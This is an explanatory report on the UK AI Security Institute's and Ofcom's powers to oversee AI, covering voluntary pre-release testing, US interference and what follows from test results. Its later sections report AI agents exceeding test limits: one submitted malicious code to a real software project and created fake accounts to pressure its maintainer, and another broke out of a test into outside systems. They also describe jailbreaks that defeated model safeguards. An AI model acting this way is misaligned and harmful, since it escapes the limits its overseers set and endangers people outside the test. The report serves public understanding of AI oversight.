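# Powers and limits of the UK AI Security Institute and Ofcom in overseeing AI systems

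## The two bodies and the source of their authority

The United Kingdom has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Two public bodies deal most directly with the risks of advanced AI models and chatbots. The AI Security Institute (the Institute) is a government research body that tests the most capable models, often before their developers release them. The Office of Communications (Ofcom), the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 (the Act), which places safety duties on certain online services, including some that use AI.

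Acts of Parliament give Ofcom the power to demand information from a company, fine it and ask a court to block its service. The Institute has none of these powers, and it tests what developers choose to show it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only new legislation could change that.

### Models, chatbots and agents

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model can lose that label within months.

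Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and let customers use the models over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it independently, and the developer cannot take it back. Open-weight models lag slightly behind the frontier. When the AI Security Institute tested two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks, they did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

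A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or xAI's Grok, is a product in which a model replies to what the user types or says. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human involvement. A single model can run a chatbot, an agent and a bank's fraud checks at the same time. The Institute examines the model, while Ofcom's powers apply to services. Whether a service comes under those powers depends largely on what its users can do there, whichever model it uses.

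### What an Act of Parliament adds

A British minister can set up a research team, hire scientists, sign agreements with companies and publish the team's findings without a specific Act, provided Parliament has voted the money. But the minister needs legal authority to force anyone to hand something over. The courts established this in 1765 in *Entick v Carrington*, after the king's messengers broke into a writer's house and took his papers on a Secretary of State's warrant. The judges held the warrant invalid because no law authorised it.

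A statutory power is one that an Act of Parliament gives, and its holder can use it whether or not a company agrees. Without such a power, an official who wants access to an AI model can ask, persuade or offer something in return, but the company may refuse.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Institute until the summer of 2026, made a similar distinction among its own public bodies. In a statement on who accounts for its money, DSIT (2026) explained that Acts of Parliament had created some of them, often with provisions on how independent of government they should be. Others were only administratively separate from the department, for focus or efficiency. The department's list includes Ofcom but not the Institute, which was part of the core department rather than a separate body of either kind.

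In his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that laws need expert institutions behind them and praised the Institute as one (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them, until it created a factory inspectorate of four men in 1833. The comparison is only partly apt, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors a right to enter mills and the powers of a magistrate, while the Institute has over a hundred technical experts but no right of entry.

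### The Institute from 2023 to 2026

The Institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The technology investor Ian Hogarth was soon leading what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October, also the day the Online Safety Act became law, Sunak announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute. The government launched it a week later at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

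The Institute's founding document is a policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers presented it to Parliament, but Parliament did not have to pass any legislation. The paper set the Institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three jobs were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and share information voluntarily between companies, governments and the public. The government's case for state involvement was that developers tested their own systems to no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and some tests, such as those on weapons, needed secret knowledge that only governments hold.

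According to the same paper, the Institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for any decision to release one. DSIT acknowledged that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do and might fail to show that its safeguards work. A licence based on such tests would have claimed more than the tests could support. That is a decent reason for not certifying models as safe, but a weaker one for giving the testers no right to see the models, since they could have that right without certifying anything.

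The paper listed four areas for early testing:

- capabilities that could help an attacker, as in cyber crime or chemical and biological science
- effects on society, among them psychological harm, biased outputs and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, where a system deceives its operators or copies itself

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, shortened the list. He announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (Kyle, 2025). Ten days later, he told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It was not chiefly concerned with free speech or with judging "what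 counts as bias and discrimination". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

Kyle presented these as the priorities the team had always had, but the 2023 paper named biased outputs and systemic discrimination as things to test for. The remit did narrow, but in mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and on the resilience of society as AI spreads. No Act defined the remit, so a minister could change it with a statement.

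The Institute is well funded for a research team inside government. The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a year, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) said the Institute had just over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026, Chancellor John Healey promised a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That figure is a total, while the £66 million is annual, so the two cannot simply be added. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute with drawing top technical people into government on lower salaries than private firms pay, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

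The AI Security Institute has no founding Act and no separate legal personality, so it cannot hold rights or bear duties in its own name. The government is therefore the party to any agreement the Institute signs with a developer.

Official web pages differ on which department the AI Security Institute now belongs to. On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and shared out its work. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, responsibility for the Institute was to move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In October, however, the Institute's home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT. On 30 November the Institute's two directors posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The small print beneath the letter also placed the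 Institute within DSIT, but called it a "research organisation".

The AI Security Institute is almost certainly part of the Cabinet Office. The lines on its website that suggest otherwise look out of date. The government's conduct since July points to the Cabinet Office, which announced the Institute's change of leadership in September in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Institute is also separate from the new AI Taskforce, which Burnham set up at the same time to run overall AI strategy and which is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce despite the shared name.

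Closeness to the prime minister can give a body a hearing that few regulators could hope for. On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the directors' letter aloud to a committee of MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the session. The directors had warned, with considerable stated uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham used the warning to open what he called a new conversation about AI, and credited Sunak with founding the Institute. But the letter did not bind any company, and it was up to the prime minister whether to act on it.

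### Ofcom

Ofcom's authority comes from three Acts. The Office of Communications Act 2002 created it as a corporate body, a legal person separate from any ministry. The Communications Act 2003 gave it most of its original work, which it took over from five older regulators of television, radio, telecoms and the airwaves. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it the regulator of online safety. Duties under that Act came into force in stages. According to DSIT, Ofcom's codes on illegal harms, which set out steps providers can take to comply, have applied since March 2025.

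Ministers keep some influence over Ofcom. DSIT classes it as a central government body with an independent board, and the Secretary of State appoints the board's chair and non-executive members. Under the Act, ministers can also set strategic priorities that Ofcom must take into account and, on limited grounds, send back a draft code for changes. But Ofcom, not ministers, decides which providers to investigate and what penalties to impose, and a provider that objects can appeal to a tribunal.

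The two bodies are also funded differently: taxpayers fund the Institute, while Ofcom gets much of its income from charges on the industries it oversees, such as broadcasting and telecoms. The Online Safety Act extends these charges to online providers whose worldwide revenue passes a threshold that ministers set by regulation.

Burnham's reorganisation affected the two bodies very differently. It moved online safety policy from DSIT to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, so Ofcom now deals with different ministers. Ofcom's powers over companies did not change, because they rest on Acts that only Parliament can repeal. A prime minister could, however, close the Institute or merge it into another team by announcement.

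Ofcom can do only what its Acts allow, so it cannot issue fines or demands over a product that falls outside their definitions, however harmful the product may be. The Institute has more freedom in this one respect, because it can start studying any model or risk that ministers consider worth studying the week it appears, if the developer cooperates or the weights are open to download.

### Regulation at the point of use

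Successive British governments have preferred to rely on existing regulators instead of creating one for AI. Their principle is that these regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans answers to the financial regulator for those decisions, while an employer that uses the same model to sift job applicants is responsible for the result under equality law. Lloyd (2025), in the House of Lords written answer *AI Security Institute*, said that data protection, competition and equality law already apply to AI, along with rules for particular sectors.

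This approach makes sense because the same model may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and the regulator of a sector usually knows which. It works less well where no regulated firm stands between the model and the harm. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software has no licence that a regulator could revoke, and the police get involved after the damage is done. The capability that made the harm possible was in the model before anyone used it, and only the developer was in a position to check for it.

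Ministers have said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, without saying who should oversee the rest. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did not say whether it would, replying that "most AI systems" should come under existing regulators at the point of use. Asked about compulsory safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the same principle held for the "vast majority" of systems and described the Institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government. Frontier models are the obvious candidates for the remainder, and Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful ones.

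The two kinds of oversight are easily confused, even in Parliament. In a Commons exchange of May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister described the rules at the point of use, a new power over chatbots and the Institute's work as parts of one system. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, objected that the Institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She was right, but the Institute could not have kept Grok off the market whatever its tests showed. Ofcom was the body with legal powers over online services.

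| | The Institute | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No founding Act; part of a government department | Office of Communications Act 2002, Communications Act 2003, Online Safety Act 2023 |
| Object of oversight | AI models, chiefly frontier models | Online services that the Act covers, with or without AI |
| Power to compel | None; developers give access voluntarily | Formal demands for information, which it is an offence to ignore |
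| Power to punish | None | Fines, with a ceiling that depends on worldwide revenue |
| Power to stop | None; it can advise developers and warn ministers | Can order a provider to remedy a breach, and can ask a court to restrict access to a service |

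## How the AI Security Institute gets access to models

The Institute, like anyone else, can use a frontier model once it is publicly released, but it wants access before then, with fewer safeguards and with the developer's engineers available to answer questions. Only the developer can grant these things, and it can refuse any of them without breaking British law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly agreed since 2024. In September 2026, however, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute, which went without them for some weeks even though both companies were willing to share them.

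### Settling the terms

The Institute has never had the capacity to test every model. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it chose models by estimating which were most likely to have harmful capabilities, based partly on the computing power used in training and how widely people would be able to use them. It then has to ask the developer for access. If the developer declines, the Institute cannot appeal to anyone or impose a penalty. It can wait for the release and sign up as a customer, which usually means testing the model with its safeguards on while the developer can see the questions.

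If the developer agrees, it settles terms with the Institute. The Institute called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published in September 2025, use the same word. (AISI is the Institute, and CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The detailed terms are not public, but these posts give a fair idea of what the companies provided.

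The developer and the Institute both have confidential information to protect. To protect the developer's unreleased product, the Institute gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name and lets only a named list of staff work on it, according to the Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The Institute wants a guarantee that the developer will not log its test questions, because a developer that kept them could train its next model to do well on them. OpenAI offers outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". If a company refused to give this guarantee, the Institute would have to drop its most sensitive questions or risk revealing them.

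Companies have reasons to agree to testing. Governments know things about weapons and hostile states that private firms do not, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the Institute with finding weaknesses that the companies then fixed. A company can also tell customers and politicians that government experts examined its model. These reasons are strongest when testing improves the product without delaying it.

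### When testing starts and how long it lasts

OpenAI let the Institute start attacking its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and the GPT-5 model in August. The two teams met about once a week. The Institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the Institute tried again. Anthropic also gave the Institute access to its systems at several stages of development and kept daily lines of communication open in critical phases. Both companies say they get more from a continuing arrangement than from a single test before launch, because testers who know a system well find subtler faults.

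The Institute would like to start testing models even earlier. It wrote in 2024 that a more sophisticated approach would test a model at intervals throughout its life, including during training if the model surpassed the best existing ones. The Institute would need to know that a model existed to do this, but no British law requires developers to tell it when they start or finish training one.

When the Institute gets access to a model late, it loses its best chance to influence the release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that a later review can still uncover problems, but the testers miss the period before launch when the developer could change the safeguards.

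Testing takes days or weeks, depending on what it turns up. In 2024 the Institute was piloting three levels:

- **Light:** automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of tests that include manual work, such as devising new attacks and having some experts probe the model.
- **Elevated:** several weeks of full expert attack, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people to carry out a harmful task.

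A worrying result at one level of testing triggers the next, so the models that most need scrutiny take the longest to test. The Institute may learn that a model needs more time only days before launch. To save time, it writes its tests, and even drafts its reports, before it receives a model. It has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release, though it said that how similar the proxy must be is an open question. If time runs out, the developer can launch anyway, and the Institute has to finish testing afterwards or cover less in its report.

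### What the developer hands over

The most important item is a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are programs that screen inputs and outputs. When a model with these safeguards refuses to help with a pathogen, testers learn that the safeguards worked, but not what the model could have done without them. The Institute therefore asks for a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals, alongside the version that the public will get. It also asks to be able to switch off other safeguards and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the testers' own examples.

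In 2025 OpenAI supplied:

- helpful-only versions of its models
- prototypes of its safeguards that it had not released
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that it uses to monitor for misuse
- accounts that its system for banning users would not shut down, and the option of disabling some other protections

Anthropic gave the Institute a similar range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. It also provided documents on how its safeguards worked and their known weaknesses, and let testers see its classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic said that without such information testers would be "searching blindly for weaknesses".

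Any of this may be missing from a given test. Without a helpful-only version, testers have to break the safeguards before they can measure what the model can do, and a low score may just mean that they failed to break them. Without the documents, they use scarce time finding out what the company already knows. A developer can also withhold its own test results, leaving the Institute with nothing to compare its findings with. The Institute's published list of what it needs does not include the weights, so testers of a closed model also rely on the company for computing time. This reliance matters more now that many tests have an agent work through a long task repeatedly.

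A test in July 2026 showed how much access the Institute can get and how quickly a company can restrict it. The Institute ran Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, with its cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection, and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute (2026) reported that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The Institute found no real-world harm and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Ticong reported that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened security. The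 pause was reasonable, but it meant that a private company had suspended part of a government's testing.

### The promises behind the access

The Institute's access depends on promises that are not legally binding. The earliest came in June 2023, when Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. He did not specify how early the access would be or which models it would cover.

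At the Bletchley summit that November, governments and leading companies turned this into a shared statement. According to the Institute's 2024 account, they "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing the next generation of AI models". The companies also agreed on a "shared objective" of supporting public trust in AI safety, and agreed to work with governments on testing for harmful capabilities. The statement set no date for access and did not oblige anyone to wait for a result, so a company could honour it while withholding any particular model.

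The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They undertook to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example those by independent testers, the companies' "home governments" or other bodies those governments thought suitable. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government. The Institute could therefore evaluate their models as an independent tester or as a body that government approved, but the commitments gave it no specific role. Signatories also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, were involved in assessing risks. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

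The British government then signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. The memorandum with Anthropic was mainly about using AI in public services. OpenAI agreed to share technical information with the Institute about its models' capabilities and security risks. Google DeepMind's arrangement with the Institute covered joint research and included access to the company's models and data. A memorandum of this kind records what the parties intend, and neither party can enforce it in court.

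Officials can still cite these documents when a company hesitates, and a company that signs one and then refuses to cooperate will probably have to explain why. But a promise to cooperate "as appropriate" lets the company decide what is appropriate.

### The access record up to the summer of 2026

The Institute initially had little access to models before their release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the Institute test their latest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. The Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, is consistent with that account, since it presented the Institute's first technical results and these came from models that were already public.

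Those reports, which critics still quote, describe a stage that ended the same year. Anthropic gave the Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version that autumn and OpenAI's o1 in December. In 2025 the Institute examined the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. By September 2026 pre-release testing of Anthropic's models was so routine that news outlets reported one case in which it was omitted.

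Google DeepMind told *Time* magazine in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Institute only after releasing the model that March. Sixty British politicians had signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was keeping them. Google had a case, because the wording of the commitments did not require it to give the Institute the model before release, or at all.

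### The American export order of June 2026

In April 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them.

By 2026 the US government was also seeking access to the companies' unreleased models. By May it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

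On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the effect as a ban on foreign users. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

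The order interrupted British use of the two models. It is less clear whether the Institute's own testers also lost access, though an order aimed at foreign users gave Anthropic little room to exempt a foreign government. If they did lose access, they regained it within weeks, since they were testing Mythos 5 in July.

On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, raised the interruption with Kanishka Narayan. He said the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks" and asked how Britain could reduce its dependence. Narayan did not dispute the delay, according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He replied that Britain should secure enough of the inputs it cannot make, buy from more suppliers, and build its own technology in selected areas. Most of his examples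 were computer chips. The plan might give Britain more bargaining power in five years, but until then it would not give the Institute access to American models before their release.

### The September request and its reversal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the Institute before a release. Anthropic offered the model only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, ran on the same underlying model but blocked sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. The Institute could have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it most needed to measure the blocked capabilities.

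The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain the decision. As Ticong notes, Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let the Institute test it. The July incident may have made the company more cautious, but there is a better explanation. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

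The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is partly reasonable, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous until people have repaired them, and each extra group with access adds some risk of a leak. But Stan quotes a senior official who defended the request to Politico on broader grounds, saying that the developers were American and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

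The policy had not kept every model from the Institute. Jones reported that the Institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release, just after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Astra may have cleared its American review in time. The next releases were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the Politico report to mean that the Institute would not get these either, but neither company confirmed this.

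Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, while most reports called it a request. "Request" is probably the right word, but the difference mattered little in practice. The same administration had forced Anthropic's best products off the market three months earlier, so both companies knew what might happen if they refused.

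The White House backed down in October. On the 11th, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the Institute early access. The Straits Times relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, also drawing on the Telegraph, credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and listed Google DeepMind among the companies concerned. DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.

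Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first report of the request to the first report of its reversal. The gap was longer for Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.1, which the Institute had missed on 1 September, almost six weeks before the reversal.

Narayan confirmed on 12 October that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The announcement did not name the models. It is good evidence that cooperation had resumed, but because Astra, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were all available to customers by then, it is weak evidence that the Institute was again seeing models before release.

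The United States has not publicly committed to not interfering with British access in future. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework provides for allied testers. The Institute now needs the developer to agree and the White House not to object. A British law compelling access would remove only the need for the developer's agreement.

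### Developers with no agreement

American reviews do not cover every developer. The process that the White House discussed with technology companies in August applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose cyber skills the Institute compared with those of closed models. Zhipu, which makes GLM, signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek did not. Neither company is known to have agreed to give the Institute models before release.

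Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the Institute needs no agreement to test the model. It can download the weights and run them on its own computers without showing anyone its test questions. It can also fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards, as any criminal with enough computing power can. This access is in some ways better than what OpenAI or Anthropic provides, and neither the developer nor the US government can withdraw it. But by the time the Institute finds a dangerous capability, anyone may already have a copy of the model.

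A closed model from a company that has no agreement with the Institute is harder to examine. The Institute can pay for the public version, but it cannot turn the safeguards off or see the company's documents, and the company can close the Institute's account. If the company offers the model only to chosen customers, or only in its own country, the Institute may be unable to test it.

Some risks appear only after release, even when the developer cooperates fully. The developer may later connect the model to web search, let it handle much longer documents, or allow customers to fine-tune it. Other people may write software that gets more out of the model than the developer did. In 2024, the Institute listed such changes as reasons to test a model again, and it may need the developer's help to do so.

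## What follows from the Institute's test results

When the Institute finds a fault in a model, it can tell the developer, brief ministers or publish. The developer decides whether to fix the fault and whether to release the model without fixing it. Ministers decide whether to change policy in response. The Institute has more say over what it publishes, although it has promised companies confidentiality and answers to ministers.

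### Repairs by developers

Only the developer of a closed model can repair it. During joint work with OpenAI on biological misuse in 2025, the Institute sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In September 2025, OpenAI said that some had led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its rules on users, and some to extra training for its classifiers.

Anthropic's account from the same month contains the clearest case of a finding that changed a safeguard. British and American government testers had built a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The jailbreak encoded the harmful exchange so that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed it. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack rather than block only that encoding. It did not say how much the Institute and the American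 testers each contributed to the discovery.

Developers also describe outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. In the card for GPT-5, from August 2025, OpenAI reported that the Institute had found several ways around the model's own refusals. A separate monitor flagged the resulting answers, but one attack got past every layer of protection. OpenAI wrote that it was fixing this vulnerability, and it released the model, reasoning that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. The Institute had no say in that decision, which may well have been sound.

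Anthropic had made a similar choice in 2024, when it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the British and American institutes had jointly tested. Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails* reports that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases. With the right software tools, the model could also match and sometimes exceed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The testers noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, so holding this one back might not have made the public much safer.

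It is hard to measure the Institute's influence from such cases. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that testers drew out more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts across 22 anonymised models, and that every model was vulnerable. That count does not cover repairs, and neither the Institute nor the companies appear to have published the share of reported weaknesses that developers fixed before release. The companies write most of the accounts of repairs, and they have more reason to mention a weakness they fixed than one they did not. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company's own testers would have found the same weakness soon afterwards.

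Fixing one weakness also gives little evidence about whether the next attack will succeed, and a test that finds no danger is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on its capabilities. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. The Institute can therefore give a developer good reason to delay a release, but rarely enough evidence to be confident that a model is safe.

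### Action by ministers

DSIT promised in 2023 that the Institute's research would inform British policy, and the findings can easily reach policymakers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jade Leung was both the Institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. A senior official at an independent regulator could not easily hold both roles.

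In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April 2026, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis warned business leaders that new models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. They cited the Institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable in this field, as Digital Watch reports in *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*.

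In May the Institute published an estimate of how fast such skills were growing, based on the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete. (In studies of this kind, a task's length usually means the time a skilled person would need for it.) That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the latest models were well above the trend. Doubling every five months would take the best models from one-hour tasks to tasks of slightly more than five hours in a year.

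The estimate entered government policy through a written statement to Parliament on 7 September. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, cited it as evidence that the means of controlling AI had to advance along with its capabilities. He then set out what the government was doing:

- £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents
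- advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, on how to deploy agents securely
- Cyber Shield, a longer-term national programme of AI-enabled cyber defence
- the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require critical services such as health and energy to manage cyber risks, including those from AI

He also promised to consider whether the country's cyber security rules should say more about autonomous AI systems, with the Institute supplying evidence.

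The finding had a modest influence on all of this. It helped ministers explain why the measures were urgent, but the £115 million came from a defence investment plan, and work on the bill had begun before May.

Almost all of these measures help Britain defend itself against dangerous models, and none restricts what a developer may train or release. Ministers can spend money and write rules for British hospitals and power companies, but they have no general power to delay an American company's launch. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

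### Publication

The public sees much less than developers and ministers do. When Raconteur profiled the Institute, it had published only two detailed evaluations of named models. The 22 models in the jailbreak figures were anonymous, so readers could learn that all of them had failed but not which had failed worst. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full description of a working attack would help attackers, and companies would share less with the Institute if they expected their weaknesses to appear in the press. But without the models' names, a hospital can't use the findings to choose between them.

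The Institute has published more since then, including its comparison of named open-weight models with closed ones. It also gives general advice, which developers are free to follow or ignore. On 12 October 2026, for example, it posted its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently needed.

A system card can fill some of the gap, but the company decides what goes into it. Companies may also have a say over what outside testers write. Liam Byrne told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator, which he did not name, had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. According to the transcript Byrne posted, Burnham replied by describing his conversations with the companies and did not address the redactions. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company could insist on similar cuts to the Institute's reports.

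Sometimes the press reveals what the Institute has not been able to test. After the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld a model, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

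### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026 the Institute had to report a failure of its own. The test in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project was part of a larger exercise, in which the Institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer rejected the code, but it admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided.

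The Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The Institute later worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind. Its findings were public by 6 August.

The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The Institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and by its own account "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits. That does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with sound instructions.

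AI developers had similar incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Meta reported a case of its own on 6 August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). So the Institute was not unusually careless, but Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the incidents, including the Institute's.

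### Who checks the tester

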